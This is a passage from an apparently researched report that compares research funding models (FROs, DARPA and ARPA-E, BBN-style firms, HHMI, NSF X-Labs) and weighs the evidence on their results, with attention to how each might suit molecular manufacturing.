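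Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical goals into the contract years ahead, but these proved too rigid because nobody could predict the right goals. FROs now have a fixed long-term aim and revise their short-term goals several times a year. They keep a few go/no-go points, at which a team tests whether the project's premise still holds and ends the project if it doesn't. A team that can rewrite its goals can also hide a failure from itself, so Convergent sits on the FROs' boards partly to hold them to their most important goals.

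An FRO's output has to be public in some form, such as released data or software, licensed inventions, or materials supplied to other laboratories. Marblestone and Gamick stress that a working demonstration isn't enough, because a tool speeds up research only if other people adopt it. Part of the job is therefore product development, which includes finding users and writing instructions. An FRO that built a new microscope tip, for example, would have to make it work in other laboratories.

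When the time is up, the FRO normally closes. Rodriques and Marblestone allowed renewal only in exceptional cases, to stop the organisation from taking on new missions just to survive. Its tool might pass to a permanent foundation, a government facility or a new company, and Convergent asks founders to plan for this from the start. Closure suits a finished dataset, but it is riskier for an atom-placing machine that only six people know how to operate, since they will be looking for new jobs just as other laboratories start asking for help.

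### What a milestone is worth

Both kinds of organisation use early reviews to avoid paying for failures. Suppose a funder backs ten projects at $20 million each, and one will succeed. Without any review, the funder spends $200 million to get one success.

Now suppose the funder reviews every project after it has spent $4 million, and the review stops 70% of the projects that would fail and none that would succeed. Of the nine failures, 6.3 on average stop early and cost about $25 million in total, while the other 2.7 run to the end and cost $54 million. The successful project costs $20 million. The total is about $99 million for one success, roughly half the cost without the review.

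The saving depends on the review being right about the good project. The table shows what happens when it isn't.

| What the review stops | Total spending ($ million) | Expected successes | Cost per success ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 70% of failures, no successes | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 70% of failures, half of would-be successes | 91 | 0.5 | 182 |
| 70% of both | 88 | 0.3 | 293 |

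If the review has an even chance of stopping the good project, nearly all the saving disappears. If that chance is above about 55%, the funder would do better with no review. In the last row, where the review can't distinguish good projects from bad ones, the funder spends the least money and gets the worst value. An agency that counts cancelled projects as evidence of discipline could mistake this for good management.

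The timing of the review also affects the cost of a success. An equally accurate review held after $12 million had been spent, instead of $4 million, would leave that cost at about $150 million. But reviewers usually have better evidence later, so the funder has to weigh a more accurate review against the extra money spent before it.

Milestones therefore help only where early results predict later ones, and sometimes they don't. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over a 240-kilometre course, and the best entrant managed 12 kilometres. A strict reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the technology was far from ready, but DARPA held a second race a year later and five teams finished it.

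In mechanosynthesis, the chemistry determines how well early results would predict later ones. If a single type of tip can perform many reactions, a team that gets the first few working reliably will probably manage the next few, and a review after two years would be informative. If every new reaction is a separate research problem, as Richard Smalley's objections imply, early success is weak evidence that more reactions will follow. A team could also pass its first review by choosing the easiest reactions, so a sensible milestone would include at least one difficult reaction specified in advance, such as adding carbon to a structure that the machine has already built.

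### Firms that live on contracts

Another way to assemble a full-time team needs much less money at the start. Eric Gilliam, writing for the Good Science Project, calls it the BBN model, after Bolt, Beranek & Newman, the firm that built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Like an FRO, a BBN-style firm has a long-term technical goal, but it pays for the work by taking on research contracts that also help it towards that goal.

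Two MIT professors founded the original BBN in the 1940s to do acoustics work that was too involved for their university laboratories. In the late 1950s it hired J.C.R. Licklider, who wanted to build computers that responded to users immediately instead of processing jobs in batches. Few customers would have paid for this directly, but the National Institutes of Health paid for a hospital administration system. That contract, worth about $10 million in today's money, covered three years of work on the computing problems Licklider cared about. When DARPA wanted a computer network in the late 1960s, BBN had been solving related problems for years, and it delivered the first four nodes within a year.

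Gilliam's other example was inside a university, at Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute. In the 1980s the institute took DARPA contracts for self-driving vehicles and created permanent posts for engineers and project managers, with the same security as professors. One of them, Chuck Thorpe, recalled a senior colleague telling him that papers and prizes didn't count: "That vehicle has to move down the road." Each doctoral student improved one component that had to fit the whole vehicle, and several might work on an especially risky one. In 1995 the team's vehicle crossed the United States, steering itself for 98.5% of the way.

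A university can do long engineering projects, as Carnegie Mellon did once it changed its criteria for promoting people. But Gilliam picked these cases because they were famous successes. To know whether this kind of contractor improves a project's odds of success, one would also have to count the similar firms and institutes whose DARPA projects failed.

Gilliam later wrote in the newsletter FreakTakes that such a firm can often start with a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with $10–100 million for an FRO. The firm has no closing date, so its staff can stay together and keep their knowledge. It risks running out of contracts, or taking any work that pays and becoming an ordinary contractor. The boundary with FROs is not sharp, since at least one existing FRO, Cultivarium, has been considering becoming a BBN-style firm.

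Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been keen to hire these firms. Gilliam, who is raising a fund to create more of them, calculates that a small group of them won more ARIA money in one financial year than all the laboratories of the University of Cambridge. The figure shows that one agency likes hiring such firms, not that they get results.

One ARIA programme is close to the soft route to molecular manufacturing. In *Universal Fabricators*, its director, Ivan Jayapurna, describes a £50 million effort to assemble new materials using designed proteins. Jayapurna has no laboratory and depends entirely on choosing and steering contractors, and most of the money is for fewer than ten teams. Jayapurna would also like a specialist firm that could take any protein sequence and deliver a usable quantity within a week. Other customers would want this service too, so the firm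 could continue after the programme ends. Custom mechanosynthesis has no comparable market yet, so a BBN-style firm working on the hard route would probably have to sell something related, such as microscope parts or atomically patterned silicon.

### Which fields suit which form

The innovation researchers Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that DARPA's approach suits research with a practical mission, on a technology early in its "S-curve", in a field where promising ideas can't find money or users through the usual channels. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort people have put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and levels off as the technology nears its limits. A modest programme might make a large difference near the bottom of the curve, but companies can usually make the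 remaining improvements themselves once a technology is near the top.

Molecular manufacturing seems to meet the last condition, if one accepts the complaints about academic careers and impatient investors. It has a goal, but no government department or industry urgently needs that goal met, and GAO's findings suggest that this would make the hand-over harder. The most doubtful condition is the S-curve. Mechanosynthesis has had little effort and made slow progress, which is consistent with being at the bottom of an S-curve but also with never taking off. A funder can therefore use this condition to avoid mature fields, but not to distinguish a young field from a hopeless one.

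The conditions that suit an FRO have more to do with the type of project. The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* (2022) gives three tests: the project must be too big for one academic laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration between several, and not profitable enough for a start-up or a company's research department. Rodriques and Marblestone add that it needs a concrete design goal and that its result should make a lot of later research faster or cheaper.

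"Build a molecular factory" fails that last pair of tests because nobody can specify the design. "Build the molecular printer" comes closer to passing because it has a known sequence of steps. The profitability test is not clear-cut, because the owners of CBN Nano Technologies have been willing to pay for the hard route. An FRO might still be worth having if the company keeps its best tools to itself.

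The disagreement over routes suggests starting with a DARPA-style programme. A manager could fund several teams on each route and give them all the same early test. Rodriques and Marblestone themselves suggested that an FRO could be the second stage of such a programme, once somebody knows what to build. If ten teams each received the example's $4 million before review, the first stage would cost $40 million. If no team passed, the funder would have learned, for about the cost of one FRO, that there was nothing yet for an FRO to build.

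## Do DARPA-style programmes produce more than ordinary grants?

DARPA-style programmes probably produce more patents than ordinary research awards, but it is much less clear whether they speed up difficult technologies. Most of the good evidence comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Department of Energy set up in 2009 on DARPA's model.

ARPA-E is easier to study than DARPA because its parent department also funds energy research in more conventional ways, which gives researchers a comparison. ARPA-E also asks outside experts to score full proposals and then lets its programme directors overrule the scores, so researchers can work out what peer review alone would have funded. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) puts the agency's budget at about $280 million a year, a tenth of DARPA's, with some 15 programme directors and an average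 award of $2.3 million.

### More patents, but no clear business advantage

A study by Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti found that ARPA-E projects are five times as likely as the US Department of Energy's other projects to produce both a patent and a scientific paper, according to a summary by ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank. But the department's science office funds basic research and its technology offices fund applied work, so an agency that works between the two would be more likely to get both from one project even if its methods were no better.

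*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) makes a closer comparison, using data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies that were no more than five years old in 2010. ARPA-E funded 25 of them that year. The others included applicants that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, and companies with awards from the Department of Energy's energy-efficiency office.

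Between 2011 and 2014 the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, after the researchers adjusted for age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. A stricter comparison of 238 closely matched companies found a similar difference, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants patented no more than other start-ups, so the difference isn't just due to inventive companies applying to ARPA-E. Companies funded by the energy-efficiency office also patented no more than other start-ups, so public money alone doesn't explain it.

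ARPA-E may still have picked companies that would have patented more anyway. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had raised venture capital, against 18% of the rejected applicants. The researchers could adjust for that, but not for what programme directors learned from reading the proposals. Directors can also encourage companies to file patents, which the agency likes to publicise. The winners' advantage remained when the researchers gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited, so extra filing probably doesn't explain all of it.

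ARPA-E companies had no clear advantage over similar start-ups in raising venture capital, surviving, being acquired or going public. But with only 25 companies, the estimate for venture capital ranged from 30% less than similar start-ups to five times as much, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit.

The winners did do much better than the rejected applicants, mainly because the rejected applicants did so badly, raising venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of other clean-technology start-ups. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts risky, expensive ideas that private investors avoid, and its money helped the winners catch up with the rest of the industry. Or perhaps its directors were good at spotting companies that were going to fail. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because ARPA-E did not allocate the awards at random. An ARPA-E spokesperson also objected,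 in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, that the study left out start-ups that grew from university projects the agency had funded.

### How managers choose and stop projects

If ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest review scores until the money ran out, 49% of the projects it chose would not have been funded. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that projects chosen despite low scores did as well as the others on short-term measures.

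This is mildly encouraging for molecular manufacturing, where reviewers are almost certain to disagree, because a director who backed a divisive proposal wouldn't necessarily get worse results in the first few years. But the argument for letting directors overrule reviewers is that they will find rare, very large successes, and equal average results don't show that they do. The comparison also leaves out the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E's directors rejected.

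Once an ARPA-E project starts, its director reviews it every quarter and rates it green, yellow or red. The National Academies found that at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and that the average project received an extra half-year and $0.2 million. The agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or less than 6%.

That is far from a review that stops most failures. If half of the 440 projects were failures and ARPA-E was right about every project it stopped, it would still have caught only about one failure in nine. In the earlier example of ten projects at $20 million each, catching one of the nine failures after $4 million would save $16 million out of $200 million.

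Directors might have saved more by being stricter, but they would also have stopped projects that recovered. About a third of the projects with a red rating had a better one by the next quarter. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a paper on how ARPA-E manages risk, reports that directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timetable they cut then produced less in the short term than uncut projects that ended up a similar size. The most likely reason is that directors cut the weak ones, although losing money halfway through could also have disrupted the research.

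Short terms for managers look less worrying in the ARPA-E records. Seventy per cent of projects changed manager at least once, and this had no measurable connection with early cancellation or with a project's final rating. Projects that changed manager were somewhat more likely to apply for a patent. But most of these projects lasted only two or three years, so they are a poor guide to a ten-year effort to build an atom-placing machine.

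### What happens when the funder names the product

A programme can also fail because the funder asks for the wrong thing. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to let applicants choose what to develop, using the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force named the product it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology the Air Force might need.

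Three evaluators scored each proposal, and awards went to the highest-ranked proposals until the money ran out. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a jump in later success at that point is probably due to the award. This method, called regression discontinuity, gives much stronger causal evidence than matching companies on their past records. The main analysis covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

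| | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first award | $50,000 for 3 months | $150,000 for 9 months |
| Chance of a later defence contract outside the scheme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant change |
| Chance of later venture capital | Up about 12 points | No significant change |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No increase |
| Chance of winning more awards from the scheme | No effect | Up, but on weak evidence |

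The open awards had better results with a third of the money. They also attracted somewhat different applicants, who were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley. To check whether the difference in applicants explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional scheme, awards increased patenting more when the topic was less specific. The margins of error are wide, but the separate checks mostly agree.

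DARPA usually sets a target but leaves the design open, which puts it somewhere between the two schemes. A call for "a thousand carbon atoms in the right places, with at most one error" would let applicants propose different tips and different chemistry. Specifying one particular tip molecule would be more like the silver-paint competition, and the Air Force results are a reason to avoid such narrow calls.

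The results don't show that a DARPA-style programme would work, because neither scheme had a manager comparing teams and moving money between them. Fifty thousand dollars is enough for a feasibility report but not for a new kind of microscope. The open competitions also seem to have worked partly because companies already had a civilian product and only needed to find a military use for it. A company working on mechanosynthesis would have no such product to adapt.

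### Patience without milestones

The best-known comparison of funding styles, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that funds people rather than projects. HHMI normally appointed them for five years, usually renewed them at least once and encouraged them to change direction when an idea wasn't working. Anyone it dropped got two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The comparison group relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grant lasted three to five years, paid for a project with deliverables agreed in advance and was hard to renew after a failure.

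Because HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, the researchers compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the HHMI group and measured how each scientist's output changed over time. The final sample had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize-winners.

HHMI support increased the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% for their year by 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower by citations than their own lowest-ranked earlier work. We would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks. The combination is harder to explain if HHMI merely picked the most talented scientists.

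This is good evidence for patient funding but not for milestones, since NIH's arrangement was the one most like a milestone. The HHMI scientists did no better than the comparison group for the first three years and outperformed it only after four or five, so a funder who judged the scheme after two years would have seen no benefit.

HHMI did hold its scientists to account, but later. It dropped about 15% of them at the end of their first term and 28% of the rest at the end of their second. Published achievements helped to predict the outcome of the second review but not of the first. A team developing mechanosynthesis might benefit from the same sequence, with an early review mainly for advice and a later one that can end the project.

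The HHMI scientists got longer funding, more freedom, better feedback and more money all at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Per dollar, they published no more papers than scientists funded by NIH. Their research also had little in common with building a molecular factory. A biologist who is free to follow a promising surprise can also abandon the tedious job of making a microscope tip work every time, and doing so would barely affect citation counts.

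The results still count against the view that academic funding has to give way to contracts and programme managers. HHMI's scientists were professors with groups of 10 to 25 people, and a better academic grant helped them. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, Goldstein said that the ARPA model is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there was no evidence it would work well for general science.

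### What lists of successes leave out

Supporters of DARPA usually begin with the ARPANET, the Global Positioning System (GPS) and stealth aircraft. Like the contractors Eric Gilliam wrote about, these important technologies were chosen as examples because they succeeded. An agency that chose 1,000 projects by lottery, each with a one per cent chance of success, could also expect to have about ten successes to cite.

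Ordinary grants have famous successes too. In 1980 NIH reviewers told the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of his NIH grant on it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique. Both supporters and critics of NIH could cite this case, because the agency paid for work that its reviewers had tried to stop.

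Credit for DARPA's successes can be just as hard to assign. DARPA helped pay for Transit, an early Navy satellite navigation system, but the Air Force led the development of GPS.

DARPA's failures get less publicity. Besides the ALASA launcher and the hypersonic glider, they include a spaceplane for which DARPA invited bids in 2016. Boeing won the contract but withdrew in January 2020, before the vehicle had flown. The Strategic Computing Initiative was a much larger disappointment. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, hoping to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason, but it fell far short of that goal. It also supported the self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon that Gilliam counts as a success, so the programme could be classed as either a success or a failure.

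An assessment of the DARPA model should also include the agencies that copied it. The National Academies describe earlier federal attempts at high-risk research that fell short, including a Department of Homeland Security agency that kept mostly to conventional projects. Adam Russell, who helped set up the health agency ARPA-H after 11 years at similar agencies, was surprised by how little anyone knew about what makes them work. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he says there are too few data and too small a sample to tell. ARPA-H began in 2022 and Britain's ARIA in 2023, so an evaluation of either could now count patents and follow-on investment, but it is too early to judge much else.

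### Why patents can't measure arrival dates

Doubling the number of patents doesn't necessarily make a technology arrive sooner. Suppose a programme doubled the number of new microscope tips that chemists invented each year. This might halve the time needed to find a good tip if many different tips would work, but it could make no difference if every tip failed because of the same poorly understood reaction. Patent counts would look equally good in both cases.

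Comparing winners with losers can also mislead when a field is small. If a new programme hired six of the ten people who knew how to build a certain instrument, its team would advance and its rivals would slow down, creating a large gap between them even if the field as a whole was moving no faster. The gap can also understate the programme's benefit if the losers learn from the winners' papers.

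Studies of these programmes may also end too soon to measure their full effect. The National Academies reviewed how technologies such as blue light-emitting semiconductors changed whole industries, and observed that their full impact took several decades to become clear. Goldstein and colleagues counted patents for four years after the awards and tracked the companies' survival for nine.

Some testimony addresses speed directly. *ARPA-E Funding Certainty Matters*, a Bipartisan Policy Center piece supporting the agency, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that without ARPA-E, projects would have ended or taken at least a decade to reach the market. This finding depends on someone's estimate of what would have happened, with no comparison group to check it. It also combines projects that ARPA-E sped up with projects that would otherwise have ended, and another team might have produced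 the latter's results anyway.

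## What have focused research organisations delivered so far?

FROs have produced useful software, data and laboratory methods, mostly in biology, but their supporters sometimes claim more than the researchers measured. Most FROs belong to Convergent Research, which Marblestone and Gamick founded in 2021. On its *About us* page, Convergent reports almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for "almost a dozen" FROs. Its public list gives no project budgets, but the total averages roughly $35 million per FRO, before subtracting what Convergent spends on its own operations.

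### The FROs launched since 2021

In 2025 Marblestone and Gamick listed nine FROs and a result for each. By April 2026 Convergent had added a tenth, CHI-FRO, to its website.

| FRO | Field | Aim | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Microbiology | Grow and engineer any microbe in a laboratory | Software that predicts growth recipes from a microbe's genome |
| [C]Worthy | Ocean carbon removal | Calculate how much carbon dioxide ocean-based methods remove | Modelling software and an atlas |
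| Dragonfly | Astronomy | Build a telescope to map very faint matter | First light on a prototype |
| E11 Bio | Neuroscience | Make brain wiring a hundred times cheaper to map | New labelling and imaging methods |
| EvE Bio | Drug discovery | Test approved drugs against many human proteins | A growing public dataset |
| Forest Neurotech | Neuroscience | Image and stimulate the brain with ultrasound | First images of human brain activity from an ultrasound chip |
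| Imprint | Immunology | Trace chronic disease through immune memory cells | A statistical model of how certain immune cells develop |
| Lean FRO | Mathematics | Build software that checks proofs | Adoption by leading mathematicians and AI companies |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) | Protein measurement | Make single-cell measurements 100 times cheaper and more accurate | 27 samples in one instrument run |
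| CHI-FRO | Artificial intelligence | Build standard computer models of the human mind | Not in the 2025 list |

Britain has at least three more focused research organisations. A government scheme gave initial support to Bind Research, which studies how drugs might act on proteins with no fixed shape. In April 2026, Convergent Research and ARIA launched Meridial, which maps connections in living brains, and Echo Labs, which works on ecology (Convergent Research, 2026). Meridial and Echo Labs came out of a competition with nearly 100 applicants, five of whom won a six-month residency.

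Lean has the clearest evidence of use. Google DeepMind's system relied on it to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company Harmonic used it to reach gold-medal standard a year later. But Lean existed before the FRO, and Marblestone and Gamick say they chose it because mathematicians could already use it to check one another's proofs. The FRO deserves credit for developing Lean further and promoting it, though companies that had so much to gain might have paid for some of that work themselves.

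Few of these projects involve much physical engineering. Dragonfly is the only one whose main product is a large instrument. Forest Neurotech builds medical devices, but it saved months of work by getting its ultrasound chip from the company Butterfly Network. PTI set out to get more from existing instruments rather than build better ones.

None of the FROs works on molecular manufacturing, although Convergent's leaders know about the field. Marblestone co-chaired the 2023 workshop on it, and the Foresight Institute helps fund Convergent. A likely reason is that nobody has brought them a specific enough project. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a December 2025 interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build and how people will use it. Or someone may have such a plan, but no donor wants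 to fund it.

### Did protein measurement become 27 times cheaper?

Supporters of FROs put a number on PTI's result more often than on any other. PTI works on proteomics, the measurement of proteins in cells, usually with a mass spectrometer, which sorts electrically charged molecules by mass. Marblestone said in the December interview that PTI had improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics 27 times. Seven months later the interviewer, Daniel Correa, who runs the Federation, wrote in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) that the cost of proteomics had fallen 27-fold, and linked to the interview as the source.

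The original measurement was neither of these. In a preprint on bioRxiv's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* channel, Derks, McDonnell and colleagues (2025) report analysing 27 samples in one run. The method works like this:

1. Attach a chemical tag to the protein fragments from each of nine samples. The tags behave alike but contain different isotopes, so each sample's fragments have slightly different masses.
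2. Mix the nine samples and start feeding them into the mass spectrometer.
3. Feed in a second set of nine a few minutes later, and then a third.
4. Use software to work out which sample produced each signal, from its mass and arrival time.

The 27-fold figure therefore compares PTI's method with running samples one at a time. Slavov's laboratory at Northeastern University, from which PTI's founders came, had already published a method for running three samples at once, using three tags, in *Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA*. The US National Institutes of Health partly funded that work. Running 27 samples at once is a ninefold improvement on that method.

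Commercial tags of a different type can already combine up to 35 samples, according to *Development of an Adaptive, Economical, and Easy-to-Use SP3-TMT Automated Sample Preparation Workflow*, so 27 is not a record for proteomics as a whole. The larger number doesn't make the commercial tags better, because the two types identify proteins in different ways.

Samples per day are a better guide to speed, and PTI's combined method can process more than 500 a day. According to *SynchroSep-MS*, a 2025 paper from researchers working on the same problem, a modern instrument handling one sample at a time can analyse two or three an hour in great detail, or about 50 to 70 a day. PTI's rate is seven to ten times as high, although its measurements may be less detailed. In a direct comparison using nine tags but no staggering, PTI's researchers collected 28,359 protein measurements, 6.5 times as many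 as the 4,340 that an untagged method collected in the same time.

None of these figures measures cost. If instrument time makes up 60% of an experiment's cost and sample preparation the rest, making instrument time 27 times cheaper would make the whole experiment only about 2.4 times cheaper. The journalist Niko McCarty reports in *How to Scale Proteomics* (2025) that sample preparation will become PTI's main bottleneck as its other methods improve.

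McCarty estimates that daily output rose by "an order of magnitude", which fits the measurements much better than a factor of 27. Convergent paid for McCarty's reporting, so the estimate isn't independent, but a roughly tenfold gain within two years of PTI's launch is impressive. A grant-funded university laboratory had invented the starting point, and a full-time team of about 22 then extended it quickly.

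A mechanosynthesis team could look for a better microscope tip the way PTI looked for its tags, by screening many candidates. PTI's chemists screened 576 compounds to find one that made protein fragments easier to detect, and in 2025 they had tested 10,000 candidate tags by August. But PTI could test its candidates on a standard commercial instrument. If each new tip took three or four days to make and test, a team working on one at a time could try only about a hundred a year unless it first built a faster way to test them.

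### The largest map of drug–target interactions?

EvE Bio started in North Carolina in 2023 as a five-year project to find the unintended effects of drugs. Most drugs act on proteins besides their intended target, which can cause side effects or suggest new uses. EvE Bio's *The Pharmome Map* describes testing 1,397 compounds, mostly drugs approved in the United States, against important families of human proteins. The team uses the same type of test within each family and releases new data about every two months.

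EvE Bio's map covers about 1,600 drugs and 85 proteins, according to an essay quoted in *Mapping off-target effects of small molecule drugs*. That would be about 136,000 pairs if EvE Bio tested every combination. Guide to Pharmacology's *Database release 2026.2* (2026) reports 24,599 interactions, which its curators collected from published research. EvE Bio's map is much larger by this measure, but the older database has numerical data on 1,823 human proteins, more than 20 times as many.

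Whether the map is the "largest" depends on what one counts. Marblestone and Gamick call it the largest public dataset on how approved small-molecule drugs interact with human receptor proteins. Correa makes a much broader claim, that it is the largest map of drug–target interactions ever built.

The consistency of the dataset may matter more than its size. Laboratories tend to publish the interactions they find but not their negative results, and their methods vary. EvE Bio reports both positive and negative results, so a researcher training a model to predict drug effects can distinguish combinations that showed no effect from those that were never tested. Few academics could build a career on running thousands of tests that mostly find nothing, so this is a good example of the gap FROs are supposed to fill.

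The map has no earlier version to measure an improvement against, so a better test of its value would be whether it changes drug developers' decisions. According to the essay, EvE Bio has already found possible new uses for existing drugs and machine-learning companies are interested, but neither has yet led to a treatment. The licence allows only non-commercial use, so companies may need a separate agreement before they can benefit.

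### The ocean alkalinity atlas

[C]Worthy's atlas estimates how efficiently a proposed method would remove carbon dioxide from the air in different parts of the world. The method adds alkaline material to seawater so that the water absorbs more of the gas, and the amount depends partly on where the material is added. MIT describes the atlas as an interactive map. [C]Worthy worked with CarbonPlan, an established climate-data non-profit, to publish its models in a form others could use.

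Nobody has calculated a multiple such as 27 for the atlas, and it would be hard to do so. The atlas provides estimates that people can use to plan projects and check claims, but it doesn't remove carbon itself. Its accuracy matters more than its coverage, because a company might use its estimates to sell carbon credits. The most useful test would be to add alkaline material at several sites and check whether the sea absorbed as much carbon dioxide as the models predicted.

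Most of the public case for all three results comes from people with a stake in FROs. Marblestone runs Convergent, and Correa helped to promote the original FRO proposal in 2020. Neither Correa's article nor Marblestone and Gamick's cites an independent evaluation. Outsiders can check much of the work, because PTI has released software and preprints, and EvE Bio has released data. It is harder to check whether the same people would have done less with an ordinary grant. ARIA's competition could have provided a comparison group of rejected applicants, but with only two winners the comparison would show very little.

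### NSF's X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has adopted a similar model on a much larger scale. In December 2025 NSF asked for comments on a plan for "Tech Labs", independent organisations that would tackle problems universities and companies struggle with. The plan resembled a proposal for 25 federally funded "X-Labs" by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In May 2026 NSF took the name "X-Labs" from Watney's proposal and announced up to $1.5 billion in funding over ten years.

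The NSF call for proposals sets out these stages:

| Stage | Length | Maximum funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | 9–12 months | $1.5 million | Form the organisation and agree a detailed plan |
| Phase 1 | 24–36 months | $50 million a year | Build the technology |
| Phase 2 | Variable | Not fixed | Refine the technology or turn the team into something more permanent |

NSF decides after each of the first two phases whether a team can continue, and it may add a Phase 3 in exceptional cases. A three-year Phase 1 at the maximum rate would cost $150 million, several times as much as a typical FRO. Richard Jones thought the same amount over ten years would significantly enlarge research on molecular manufacturing. The whole initiative averages $150 million a year, enough for only three labs at the maximum rate, so NSF will have to give most labs much less or support very few of them.

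Each team proposes milestones, and NSF pays only after accepting evidence that the team has met them. Teams can ask to renegotiate a milestone if the technology changes. Paying afterwards protects taxpayers, but it could be difficult for a new non-profit with no savings. A lab spending $50 million a year would need about $12.5 million to cover each quarter's costs before NSF paid.

NSF also tests whether a lab is independent. By Phase 1 the lab must control its own budget, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without needing a parent institution's approval, and it should make important decisions "in days not weeks". Its leaders must normally work there full-time. A university can host a team during Phase 0, but a professor probably couldn't lead an X-Lab while keeping a normal university job.

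X-Labs also have a more commercial aim than FROs. An FRO exists to produce something public, whereas NSF wants X-Labs to develop their technology until private investors will pay to expand it. NSF does also require a plan for making the technology widely accessible. The other founder of the FRO idea, Sam Rodriques, said in the December interview that public money would do most good on work that was "deeply pre-commercial", or on open-source tools. The NSF call excludes incremental projects and technologies that already attract substantial private investment, so the two aims may be compatible at first. They could conflict later, when a lab has to decide whether to give away its best tool or license it to a company.

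By November 2026 NSF had published calls on five topics:

- **Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging**, from May
- **Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics**, from May
- **Super Intelligence for Physical Systems**, from September
- **From Sequence to Function**, from October
- **Computation at the Limit of Physics**, from November

NSF had listed no awards on its X-Labs page by 3 December 2026. It had expected to choose teams in the first half of the year, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* later gave December as the start of Phase 0. Applicants for at least one later topic have until February 2027 to submit written proposals, according to CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* page. Even a team that starts in December won't reach Phase 1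 until autumn 2027, so there is no evidence yet from X-Labs on whether the model works.

The White House has already encouraged more of these organisations, urging federal agencies in *Science A New Golden Age* (July 2026) to support "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations".

### Azoulay's case for keeping grants

Pierre Azoulay, the MIT economist who co-wrote the study of Howard Hughes biologists, criticised X-Labs in a 2026 essay in *Science*. According to *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale*, a sympathetic summary by the engineer and blogger Pacheco-Torgal (2026), Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative and waste scientists' time. But he argues that funding institutes instead doesn't remove bureaucracy. An institute's leaders decide who gets money, and they may become a new hierarchy that is rigid, hard to hold to account and able to reward its friends.

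Grants also have advantages that reformers might overlook. Scientists with their own grants can move to another university, follow their own ideas and apply to several funders. The grant system pays to train graduate students, and future research, including at X-Labs, depends on them.

Pacheco-Torgal considers mobility most important, because researchers with a bad boss can leave and take their grant with them. Pacheco-Torgal also thinks the Howard Hughes Medical Institute succeeded because it was a private foundation that chose people strictly and was willing to drop them, and doubts that a government programme would do the same.

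These objections apply more strongly to permanent institutes with guaranteed budgets than to FROs. An FRO that closes after five years has little time to become a self-serving bureaucracy, and an X-Lab loses its income if it misses its milestones. The risk of bureaucracy grows if NSF keeps renewing the same labs through Phases 2 and 3.

The point about mobility applies to FROs of any duration. Suppose a chemist at a mechanosynthesis FRO became convinced that the team's chosen tip would never work. A professor with a grant could try a different tip, but the chemist would have to persuade the chief executive or resign, and resigning would bring no money to test the alternative. This is a serious drawback when experts disagree about the right approach, as they do in molecular manufacturing. Training also matters in that field, because it has so few specialists that a large team would be hard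 to staff unless universities trained more.

Correa mainly replies that X-Labs are a small experiment and leave the grant system in place. They account for about 2% of NSF's budget, will receive money for a limited time and should close when they reach their goals. Correa expects some to fail, and wants NSF to keep them accountable by telling the public what it funded and what resulted, without requiring approval for every step.

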